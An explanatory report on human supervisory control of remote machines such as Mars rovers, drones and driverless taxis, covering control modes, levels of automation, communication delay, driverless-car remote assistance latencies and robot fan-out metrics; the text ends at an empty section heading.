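# Human Oversight and Autonomy in Remote Systems: Measuring Interventions, Response Time, Recovery and Survival

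## Direct remote control, remote assistance and delegated control

A remote system is a machine or group of machines whose human operators are elsewhere and can reach it only through a communication link. Examples include Mars rovers, undersea vehicles, military drones, driverless taxis and the unattended modules of a space habitat. The operators cannot inspect the machine in person, so they rely on video or sensor readings sent over the link, and they send their commands back the same way.

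Anyone who runs a remote machine has to decide how much to control by hand and how much to leave to the machine. People have argued over this since the start of human spaceflight. *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* (Sim, Cummings and Smith, 2008) recounts that the engineers of the Apollo spacecraft first imagined astronauts making only one decision, whether to abort in an emergency. The astronauts fought for more control. The same dispute arose over the landing of the Space Shuttle and then over plans for a new lunar lander, and the paper notes that the arguments on both sides had stayed largely qualitative. Four measures can make them quantitative: how often and for how long people must intervene, how fast they respond, how quickly the system recovers from a failure, and how many units survive.

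### Three ways to run a machine from a distance

Under direct remote control, also called teleoperation, the operator issues the commands for each action or repair from a distance. When Sim and colleagues wrote, US Air Force pilots landed Predator drones this way, even though the aircraft could land themselves. The Army let its Shadow drones land automatically on similar missions. The two services had different rules, and Sim and colleagues suspect that the Air Force's reflected a cultural resistance to automation. The organisation therefore chooses the control mode, within the limits of what the machine can do.

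Under remote assistance, a person answers a machine's requests for information or suggests an action, while the machine controls its own movements. The driverless taxi company Waymo uses this approach, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car's driving system sends a request for information, and an agent replies with advice that the system can use or reject. By Waymo's own figures, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Not every car is on the road at once, so each agent probably covers fewer active cars than that. Waymo puts the median link latency, the one-way signal time between car and agent, at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. This delays the advice but does not affect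 the steering, which the car does itself.

Under delegated control, the machine carries out a goal or handles faults by itself and calls a person only when it cannot. Spacecraft have long done this. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes craft that react to an internal fault by preserving their basic health and then contact Earth for guidance on how to recover. Engineers call the reduced mode in which a machine waits for help a safe state. NASA's Mars rovers also drive long distances by themselves and pick some of their own scientific targets. The paper characterises autonomy in these settings as independent decision-making within authority that people have delegated and bounded. It also quotes NASA's distinction between automation, which follows a pre-planned set of instructions, and autonomy, the capacity to achieve goals while operating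 independently of external control. A heater on a timer is automated, while a rover that receives a destination and finds its own way around the rocks has some autonomy.

The boundaries between the modes are loose. A Waymo car operates under delegated control most of the time and receives remote assistance when it calls for help. When a spacecraft calls Earth for help, engineers may go beyond advice and take over the repair command by command.

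The modes also need very different numbers of staff. Sim and colleagues count more than 150 people working directly in Mission Control during a Shuttle flight. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the traditional practice of staffing a control room for each spacecraft is becoming infeasible as the number of objects in the nearer regions between the Earth and the Moon grows. They say this pressure and the shortage of ground stations are partly why agencies are turning to autonomy. Cost and staffing encourage delegation whether or not it gives better results, so the results are worth measuring separately.

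### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Human-factors researchers call the middle and upper parts of this range supervisory control. Sim and colleagues define it as a human operator interacting intermittently with a computer, receiving feedback from it and giving commands to the process that the computer runs. The operator usually divides attention among several tasks. The work is a cycle of five functions: planning a task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring what it does, intervening when the plan has run its course or the computer needs help, and learning from the result. An operator of an undersea robot arm, for example, might work out how to take a nut off a bolt, record the motions, watch the arm repeat them, stop it when the wrench slips, and record a better version for the next bolt. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) uses the same cycle to study software developers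 who supervise AI coding agents.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe supervisory control as two loops. In the upper loop, the person and the robot exchange information and instructions. In the lower loop, the robot senses the world and acts on it. With several robots, all the lower loops can run at once, but they assume that the person attends to each robot in turn and so can close only one upper loop at a time. The number of robots one person can run at once, called fan-out, depends on how well the lower loops perform while the person is attending to other robots.

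In the 15 years before the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation created more and more jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. When the automation works well, the operator may have little to do for hours and then have to handle a difficult fault.

The best-known attempt to grade the range comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. They set out a scale of ten levels, which Sim and colleagues reproduce:

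- At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options: a complete set at level 2, a short list at level 3, a single suggestion at level 4.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts by itself. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and at level 9 reports only if it decides to.
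- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 arguably matters most for a remote system. Two machines might propose the same action, but if the operator is busy or the link is down, the one at level 5 does nothing, while the one at level 6 acts once the veto time runs out.

A single number can't fully describe a machine's automation, because running the machine involves several jobs that can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four of them: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. For example, a habitat module's sensors might check its air pressure every second and its software might work out which valve is leaking, while a person decides whether to close the valve. The module's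 sensing is almost fully automatic but its deciding is manual, so neither "level 2" nor "level 9" describes it.

Designers often automate these jobs unevenly because a person can check a mistaken reading before anything happens, whereas a mistaken action has already changed the machine. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces a distinction between information and control through the older literature: automated monitoring supplies only information, although software has selected it, while automated action supplies directives.

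Later scales show the same unevenness. At the third of the four grades in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), the ground software acts on faults without human approval but must still submit its plans for the whole mission to people. Even at the fourth, "full automation", people check the software's decisions on a regular schedule. The standard scale for cars runs from 0 to 5. In Hobbs and colleagues' summary, the human is in primary control up to level 2 and the automation from level 3, where the car may still prompt the human to take over. They also describe an aviation scale that defines its levels separately for tasks such as navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems.

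Replying to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems, and that the gap between the models' predictions and real observations is frustrating. They want researchers to move from constrained artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. On that view, the levels are a useful vocabulary for stating who does what, but they do not predict how long a recovery will take or how many machines will be left at the end, so those need to be measured.

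### One fault from onset to repair

All four measures apply to the same chain of events, but at different points. Suppose the coolant pump of an unattended module fails at noon. The module runs under delegated control, and its operator also looks after other modules. The clock times are invented.

| Time | Step | What happens | What starts or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Onset | The pump stops | Recovery time starts |
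| 12:04 | Detection | The module's software registers a rising temperature | |
| 12:06 | Request for help | An automatic restart fails, and the module sends a request | Response time starts, if counted from the request |
| 12:06 to 12:25 | Wait | The operator is busy with another module | |
| 12:25 | Contact | The operator opens the module's display | Interaction time starts |
| 12:25 to 12:42 | Diagnosis | The operator works out what failed and what the module has tried | |
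| 12:42 | Command | The operator orders a switch to the spare pump | The count of interventions rises by one |
| 12:42 | Effect | The command arrives within a second, and the spare pump starts | Response time stops |
| 12:45 | | The operator confirms that the pump is running and turns to other work | Interaction time stops |
| 13:00 | Normal function restored | The temperature is back in its usual range | Recovery time stops |

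The recovery took 60 minutes but occupied the operator for only 20. Those 20 minutes are the interaction time, which is how long a machine that needs attention occupies its operator. The other 40 minutes went on detection, waiting and cooling, and the operator could not have shortened them by working faster on this module.

Response time depends on where the clock starts. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) allows two starting points: when the robot first asks for help, and when the operator first recognises the problem. The pump's response time is 36 minutes from the request, 17 from the operator's recognition of the problem, and 42 from the fault itself. Each figure is correct, but a comparison that mixes them would be worthless. The paper also suggests splitting response time into four parts: delivering the request, noticing it, understanding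 the situation and planning, and carrying out the plan. A poor link lengthens the delivery, while an overloaded operator or a confusing display lengthens the other parts, so the split helps an engineer see what to fix.

A count of interventions means little unless the term is defined. In the broad sense, an intervention is any occasion on which a person changes what the machine does or would have done. Steinfeld and colleagues use the word only for unplanned interactions, so a scheduled change of instructions would not count. Even the broad definition misses some of the work in remote assistance. If a car rejects an agent's advice and carries on as it would have done anyway, the agent has spent time on it without changing anything, so the count leaves that work out.

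Survival depends on whether the repair comes before the harm becomes irreversible. The time from a fault to irreversible harm, if nobody acts, is called the time to effect. If the module could last two hours without coolant, it survived, because the spare pump started after 42 minutes, with 78 minutes to spare. If the operator had been busy with other modules until two o'clock, the module would have been lost, even with the same pump, fault and repair.

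The response to a real fault can be hard to time. About a week after the Mars rover Spirit first rolled onto the Martian soil, it stopped communicating with Earth for three days. When operators began to receive data again, according to Sim and colleagues, the rover's software was rebooting itself hundreds of times a day. The fault was in how the rover stored data in its flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The operators commanded Spirit to start up from its temporary memory, identified the error and disabled the flash memory. They later modified the flash memory so that normal operations could resume. They sent a command before they had finished the diagnosis. There was no clear request for help from which to time their response, because the loss of contact was itself the sign of trouble. The end of the recovery is also debatable, since the rover was usable once the operators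 had disabled the flash memory but returned to normal only after they had modified it.

Sim and colleagues count seven failures during the rover missions up to that time that would have ended or severely limited the work if people had not solved them remotely. They conclude that the missions succeeded only because people collaborated with the automation rather than only supervising it. The cases show that the rovers could not have coped alone, but they are weaker evidence of how much control people should keep in general, because the list leaves out faults that the rovers cleared without help.

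The pump example also assumes that the machine can tell when it is in trouble. Steinfeld and colleagues note that the less a robot can recognise this, the more people have to watch it. If the module never detects a fault, it sends no request, and an operator who relies on requests may not learn of the fault until it has caused harm.

### An invented site with 20 modules

Field records rarely show the same site run in two ways, so this example uses an invented habitat with made-up numbers to show how the measures behave. The habitat has 20 unattended modules and one operator, and it runs for 1,000 hours. Faults occur on average twice an hour across the habitat, or once every 10 hours per module. The rate is high so that queues can form.

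| | Direct remote control | Delegated control |
|---|---|---|
| Faults across the site | 2 an hour | 2 an hour |
| Faults that the modules clear themselves | None | 75%, almost at once |
| Faults that reach the operator | All | 25% |
| Operator's average time per repair | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The site loses a module if a fault lasts | More than 2 hours | More than 2 hours |

An escalated fault is one the machine could not resolve and passed to a person. In this example it takes twice as long to repair as a fault under direct control, because the operator must first work out what the module has already done.

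In this set-up, faults arrive at random, so the time since the last fault doesn't help predict the next one. Repair times follow an exponential distribution, so if the average repair takes *m* minutes, the chance that a repair takes longer than *t* minutes is e^(−t/m). About 37% of repairs take longer than the average, and a few take much longer. The operator takes jobs in the order they arrive and finishes every one, even when the module has already passed the two-hour limit. The site replaces lost modules, so there are always 20 in place and the fault rate stays the same.

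The example is also simpler than the pump fault because it leaves out detection time, link delay and the time a module takes to settle after a repair. A fault that reaches the operator therefore lasts for its wait in the queue plus the time the operator spends on it.

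## How communication delay slows direct control

The invented habitat ignores link delay, so its operator always sees the modules as they are at that moment. Real operators see the scene slightly late because video takes time to reach them, and their commands take more time to travel back. With a link latency of 150 milliseconds each way, a machine responds to a scene that is 300 milliseconds old, plus the operator's reaction time. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds.

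Delay causes the most trouble when the operator tries to correct a mistake. Suppose a rover is drifting left and the round-trip delay is one second. The operator steers right, but for the next second the video still shows the rover drifting left, so the operator steers further right. Then both corrections show up on the screen together, the rover swings too far, and the operator overcorrects the other way. Driving more slowly makes the swings smaller. If the delay is long enough, the operator does better to make one move, stop, and wait to see the result before making the next, a strategy researchers call move-and-wait.

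### What each check costs

Engineers have known since the 1960s that they can predict how long the move-and-wait strategy takes. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a simple remote hand, with signal delays of up to 3.2 seconds. They found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict a person's completion time with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the method to more complex tasks. Most of his operators adopted move-and-wait spontaneously. He found that completion time under this strategy depends on the sequence of open-loop movements, which the operator makes without seeing their effect.

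In its simplest form the relation is:

T = T₀ + N × d

T is the task time with the delay, T₀ is the task time without it, N is the number of open-loop moves (each followed by a wait), and d is the round-trip delay. The 1963 version also includes a short reaction time. An engineer can measure T₀ and N in a laboratory with no delay and then estimate how long the same task would take on the Moon.

N depends mostly on how precise the job is, because a tight fit needs more small corrections. Black (1970), supervised by Sheridan, tested this in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*. Because Ferrell's remote hand could only move in two directions and grip, Black used a mechanical arm that copied the full movement of the operator's arm and hand. He delayed the camera's picture by recording it on one videotape recorder and running the tape through a second, which played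 it back 3.5 seconds later. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg, each in an easy and a hard version. In the peg task, the half-inch peg went into a one-inch hole in the easy version and a hole only an eighth of an inch wider than the peg in the hard version.

Black's operators could do all of this with move-and-wait, and the completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found. The delay slowed the final positioning most, and this step consistently took up a larger share of the total time than it did without a delay. The sample was small, with three people, but the result fits the formula because the operators needed to check most often during the final positioning.

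The same arithmetic works for a repair at the invented habitat that would take 10 minutes under direct remote control with no delay and involve 40 moves that the operator has to check. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the round-trip light times for the Moon and for geostationary orbit, the high orbit in which a satellite stays above one point on the Earth. Black gives five to six seconds for a round trip to the Moon through a relay satellite, and the table uses six. A signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and the table uses 10 minutes each way.

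| Link | Round-trip delay | Time spent waiting | Length of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Geostationary orbit | 0.24 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 minutes 10 seconds |
| Ground network, 150 milliseconds each way | 0.3 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 minutes 12 seconds |
| Moon, light time only | 2.56 seconds | 1 minute 42 seconds | 11 minutes 42 seconds |
| Moon, through a relay satellite | 6 seconds | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
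| Mars | 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 30 minutes |

The ground network appears slightly slower than the link to geostationary orbit because the orbital figures count only light travel time. Turyshev points out that even in low Earth orbit, video encoding, ground routing and command authorisation add much more delay than the few milliseconds light takes to make the round trip. Operators may also not pause after every move at delays this short, so the first few rows are rough estimates.

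On the Moon, the repair takes longer but is still possible. If every repair were like this one, two faults an hour would occupy the operator for 28 minutes of each hour through the relay satellite instead of 20, and the queue of waiting modules would be longer. On Mars the method fails, because a 20-minute round trip would leave the operator time for only five checked moves before the two-hour limit.

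### How much delay a task can stand

Move-and-wait works only if the task does not change during the delay. It suits blocks and pegs, which stay where they are while the operator looks at an old picture, but not a ball in the air.

In *ExtremControl* (2026), researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Carnegie Mellon University built a system in which a humanoid robot copies a person's movements with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. They estimated that earlier humanoid systems lagged by more than 150 milliseconds, and many by 200 or more, which is about as long as a person takes to react. They then deliberately slowed their own system by holding back the movement data, and ran each task ten times at each delay setting.

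| Approximate latency | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 80% | 7.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 60% | 3.6 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| 150 milliseconds | 30% | 1.3 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| 200 milliseconds | 20% | 1.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

With ten trials, ping-pong returns fell from eight balls to two. Balancing performance had already halved at a delay of 100 milliseconds. The robot could still stack cubes at the slowest setting, but it took about a third longer. The size of that slowdown is uncertain because stacking times varied between trials, with a standard deviation of 2 to almost 4 seconds. The researchers attribute the losses on the fast tasks to the delayed view, which made the operator's corrections arrive too late.

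Driving falls between the two, because the driver can slow down but other road users may not. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten people to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100, and recorded the drivers' electrical brain activity and the robot's speed and path. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly but still strayed further from the route. The first statistically significant change in both speed and accuracy came when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. The brain signals changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that other research associates with a heavier mental workload. The drivers may therefore have been working harder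 to compensate for the delay before it affected their driving.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between 400 and 500 milliseconds and suggest 400 as the maximum allowable delay. That limit is generous, because driving was already measurably worse at 300. With only ten participants, the lack of a significant difference between 400 and 500 is also weak evidence that the effect had levelled off. Because the test compared neighbouring steps, the threshold of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends partly on which delays the researchers chose to test.

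The usual reference for driving on real roads is a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*. Safety advocates cite it for the claim that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, and Chen and colleagues took their measure of path accuracy from it.

Operators tolerate much longer delays when they control the pace. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, put the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people moved and paused, which took longer but kept them accurate. When the researchers imposed a pace and a 90-second limit to stop people pausing, errors kept growing as the delay rose beyond 1.5 seconds, and some participants could not finish in time. This is probably the most direct evidence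 that move-and-wait works by trading time for accuracy.

No single latency is safe for all remote operation. A delay of a tenth of a second spoils a game of ping-pong and a few tenths spoil driving, but several seconds are tolerable for stacking blocks. The tolerable delay depends on how quickly the situation changes by itself and whether the operator can stop it from changing.

### What the driverless-car companies report

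Nobody has settled which kind of task remote assistance is. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies to ask about the people who assist their cars remotely. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) draws on the replies and lists the latencies that the companies disclosed.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
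| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US agents, 250 to agents abroad | None published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | None published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 from agent to car | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office describes a range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because an operator's advice depends on the round-trip delay. Motional has the highest car-to-agent figure in the table, but its round trip is 380 milliseconds, compared with about 500 for Waymo's agents abroad if both directions take the same time. By the standard of the simulated driving experiment, which measured delay over the whole loop, most of these links would be too slow for comfortable remote driving.

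The companies reply that their staff are not driving. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless truck company says that its specialists can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be safe, because it would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with their actual surroundings, even if the person giving it was looking at an out-of-date picture. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. May Mobility, Motional and Nuro also say that their cars can refuse unsafe suggestions.

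Waymo adds that the signal's travel time is only a small part of the total. It says the average time from a car's request to the arrival of advice, including the agent's reading and typing, is "a matter of seconds". If so, cutting the latency from 250 to 150 milliseconds would barely change how quickly a car gets help. Markey had asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's action until the car carries it out, but most of the figures in the table cover only the signal's travel time.

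Markey's office mainly objects that neither federal standards nor research has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, so each company has in effect set its own threshold. The office also points out that many of the cars pull over when they lose a good connection, which works only if they can reach a safe place without help. If a car needs remote advice to get out of danger, the delay could matter a great deal.

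Without research on remote assistance, the companies can't show that a delay of 250 milliseconds is safe, and critics can't use a figure for remote driving to show that it is unsafe. The companies' argument is strong for hazards that the car's own sensors can detect. If a cyclist rides into the suggested path while the advice is on its way, the sensors should detect the cyclist, so the age of the agent's picture hardly matters.

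The argument is weaker when the car requests help because it can't interpret the scene. Suppose it can't tell whether a police officer is waving it through or holding it back. The agent answers "go", and a moment later the officer raises a hand. The car is then supposed to reject the outdated advice using the same judgement it lacked when it requested help. Wrong advice can get through even when the car is able to reject it, as happened when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus, a case examined in a later section. The most helpful testing would give cars deliberately outdated advice at various delays and count how often they follow it. None of the companies' letters reports such a test, although Waymo says it checks with every software release that the system refuses unsafe paths.

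### Tesla's limits on remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may sometimes drive the cars remotely. In its reply, Tesla says that operators don't drive the cars in normal service and can take direct control only when every other kind of help has failed. The car must be moving at 2 miles an hour or less when the operator takes over, and the software then limits it to 10 miles an hour. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a slightly stricter rule, that the car must be stationary when direct control starts. The system must also check the quality of the connection and the health of the car before it accepts commands. Direct control is meant for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive.

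Tesla doesn't explain how it chose 10 miles an hour, but a low cap makes sense because the distance a car covers before it responds to the operator is its speed multiplied by the round-trip delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that distance is 4 metres at 30 miles an hour, 1.3 metres at 10 and about 27 centimetres at 2. At low speed, the operator can also stop the car and wait for a fresh picture. Tesla did not disclose its latency, so outsiders can't calculate the distance for its cars or judge whether 10 miles an hour is slow enough.

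Waymo keeps a more limited tool for the rare case when a car has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. When Waymo replied to the senator in February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The company says it doesn't use remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than advice is.

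### Ways to reduce the waiting

Engineers can shorten some delays. The humanoid project cut about 70 milliseconds by changing how the robot's motors follow their targets, without altering the communication link. But nobody can shorten the light time to the Moon, so d in the formula is fixed there, and the only way to save time is to reduce N, the number of times the operator has to stop and look. Each of the main remedies does this by giving some of the operator's work to the machine or to a computer beside the operator.

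One remedy is a predictive display. A computer on the operator's side tracks the commands whose effects haven't yet appeared in the video and draws where the machine should be once they take effect. The operator can then steer the drawing without waiting for the video. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested the idea on 30 people, who steered a vehicle along a course at 2 to 5 miles an hour while their commands took 2.6 seconds to arrive, about as long as a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. At the top speed the vehicle travelled nearly 6 metres before it responded. The prediction is only as good as the computer's model of the vehicle, and it doesn't account for a person stepping into the road, so the display helps most in places where little else moves.

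Waypoint commands leave more of the control to the machine. The operator marks one or more points, and the machine works out the steering and speed to reach them. Forty small moves might become three or four waypoints. On the Mars link in the table, four waypoints would cut the repair from 13 and a half hours to an hour and a half, within the two-hour limit, provided that the machine can do everything in between. The humanoid experiments also show, on a much smaller scale, why it helps to give a machine its upcoming movements. Controllers given the next 0.64 seconds of movement kept their lag to about 20 milliseconds regardless of how the researchers tuned the motors, while controllers given only the present moment needed the right tuning to keep up.

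A third remedy is to let the machine refuse or stop a movement by itself. With local collision avoidance, it won't drive into an obstacle even if the operator tells it to. With guarded motion, it moves until it touches something and then stops. The operator can then order a larger move without checking halfway, because the machine will stop instead of crashing if the order was a mistake. The driverless-car companies describe the same arrangement when they say their cars can reject advice.

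For an orbital data centre, Turyshev prefers supervised autonomy and guarded motion to continuous joystick control at the delays of geostationary orbit and the Moon. Robots would swap standard computer cartridges on their own once a person had approved the plan. Because the robot might be out of contact with the ground, a swap that failed partway would have to leave the cartridge held in place and electrically safe. For unfamiliar mechanical work, a person would stay in control while the robot avoided collisions and limited its own force. The paper is a design study of a facility that doesn't exist yet, so these are engineering judgements rather than results.

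Automating the routine work leaves people with the awkward jobs, such as fitting a cable by hand or repairing a badly bent structure. Turyshev regards full autonomy for these jobs as still speculative, because engineers would find it hard to certify that a robot had understood the damage and chosen the right tool. These jobs probably also need the most small corrections, so communication delay slows them the most.

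## How often operators must step in, and how much of their time it takes

Automating a machine's routine moves reduces the number of commands an operator sends, but each remaining command may take more thought. The time saved depends on how often the machine needs attention and for how long. Researchers use these two measures to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can run at once.

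### Neglect time and interaction effort

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich explain it with a simple robot. The operator gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If the nearest tree in its path is 40 seconds away, the operator can ignore it for 40 seconds. Because obstacles are at different distances on different trips, the robot's average effectiveness declines gradually with the time since it last received attention. The neglect time is how long this average takes to fall below a threshold the researcher chooses.

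The same robot therefore has a shorter neglect time if the researcher sets a stricter threshold or puts more trees in its way. A neglect time applies to a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place, so it has to be measured again at another site.

Interaction effort is the work an operator does to get the robot going again. In the simplest case it is measured in minutes and equals the interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. They think the physical work of giving commands is rarely the largest part. This makes the effort hard to measure, because an observer can't tell whether an operator is thinking about the robot or daydreaming.

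Suppose that a robot needs two minutes of instruction and then works by itself for eight. Each cycle lasts ten minutes and takes up two of the operator's, so the robot demands a fifth of the operator's attention. Five such robots would fill the operator's time completely. In symbols, with IE for interaction effort and NT for neglect time:

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE

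Under direct remote control, neglect time is close to zero, so attention demand and fan-out both approach 1, and each machine needs its own operator. Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or reducing interaction effort, but a change that improves one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator would be worse off.

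The formula also assumes that helping one robot takes the same effort however many there are. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more of them to choose between and more situations to keep in mind. Software can choose for the operator, but this has drawbacks, which they illustrate with a security guard watching cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder may slip past between views. If it shows the camera that detects the most movement, the guard sees mostly waving trees on a windy night.

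### How researchers measure fan-out

One method is to give people more and more robots until the team's performance levels off. The number of robots at that point is the fan-out. This method directly measures how much each extra robot improves performance, but the researcher has to repeat the task many times at every team size.

The other method gives each person far more robots than anyone could manage and counts, at regular intervals, how many are doing useful work. The average count is the fan-out. Both methods can underestimate fan-out if the task limits how many robots can work at once before the operator's attention does. For example, two targets need at most two robots, and a crowd of robots starting in the same corner will block one another.

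Researchers can also measure how much attention a single robot demands by giving its operator a second task. Olsen and Goodrich suggest counting birds along the robot's route or doing mental arithmetic. If a new control screen lets people find more birds without slowing the robot, it must have reduced the attention the robot demands. In an earlier experiment they cite, people did many more arithmetic problems when the robot handled more of its own driving.

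None of these figures measures whether the work is going well. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the obstacle that stops it. This makes performance worse if the aim is to reach a target quickly.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the effect in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. Simple robots drove straight at their goal and stopped at any obstacle, while bouncing robots could deflect off obstacles and keep going. Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed and counted how many were active on average. The last column below multiplies speed by the average number of active robots, which gives a rough measure of how much ground the team covered.

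| Robot type | Speed setting | Fan-out (robots active on average) | Speed × active robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bouncing | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Slowing the simple robots to a third of their top speed nearly tripled the fan-out, but the team covered about the same ground. With the bouncing robots, the slowest team had the highest fan-out but covered little more than half as much ground as the fastest.

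Better robots raised fan-out in a more useful way. In a maze where obstacles filled 35% of the space, people kept an average of 1.5 simple robots active, 2.9 bouncing robots, and 5.1 robots that could detect nearby obstacles and plan a way around them. Olsen and Wood calculated from these results that interaction effort was about the same for all three types, as they had predicted from the robots' identical controls. Shrinking the display so that people had to scroll raised the calculated effort by 25 to 46%.

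### Joystick, junction and region commands

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured how quickly a robot's performance declines when its operator looks away. In the study, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes in one of three ways. With teleoperation, the student steered by joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. With point-to-point control, the student told the robot what to do at the next junction, such as turn left. With scripted control, the student set a series of waypoints.

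Students could work with a robot for as long as they liked. The computer then locked them out for a set time, from 5 to 60 seconds depending on the method, and gave them a second robot to guide or some two-digit sums to do. The researchers scored each robot by how fast it was approaching its goal, as a share of the best possible speed.

Neglected robots returned to peak performance fastest under joystick control. But after 30 seconds of neglect, scripted robots were still working at about 40% of capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped. Students had to attend to a joystick robot almost constantly to keep it at an average of just 30% of capacity. Point-to-point control needed much less attention, and scripted control needed even less.

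The advantage shrank when eight students repeated the comparison with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris while they neglected it. Point-to-point control reached a higher peak performance than scripted control, although its performance still decayed faster. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the robot's poor estimate of its own position, because of which a waypoint on the map didn't always match the right spot in the building. Delegating more to the robot saved attention only to the extent that it could carry out its instructions.

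The group then studied teams of three robots. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, describe region commands, which delegate more to the robot. The operator drops a marker on the map, and the robot plans its own route to that region, even through parts of the maze it hasn't explored. The researchers measured neglect and interaction with 13 people who guided one or two robots, and used the results to predict how long one person with three robots would take to collect nine goals. They then timed 23 new people (24 in the 2005 account). As predicted, teams generally finished sooner when more of their robots took region commands.

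The model's predictions failed in the most complex mazes when most of the robots needed instructions at every junction. People finished much faster than predicted because they stopped trying to keep every robot busy. Instead, they parked the robots in different parts of the maze and waited until a goal appeared near one of them. The model does not account for operators changing strategy under pressure, but it still ranked the teams in almost the right order.

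The 2003 paper also found that each way of commanding a robot had a level of attention demand at which the robot performed best, and that giving the robot more operator time beyond that level made it perform worse.

### Why the formula promises too many robots

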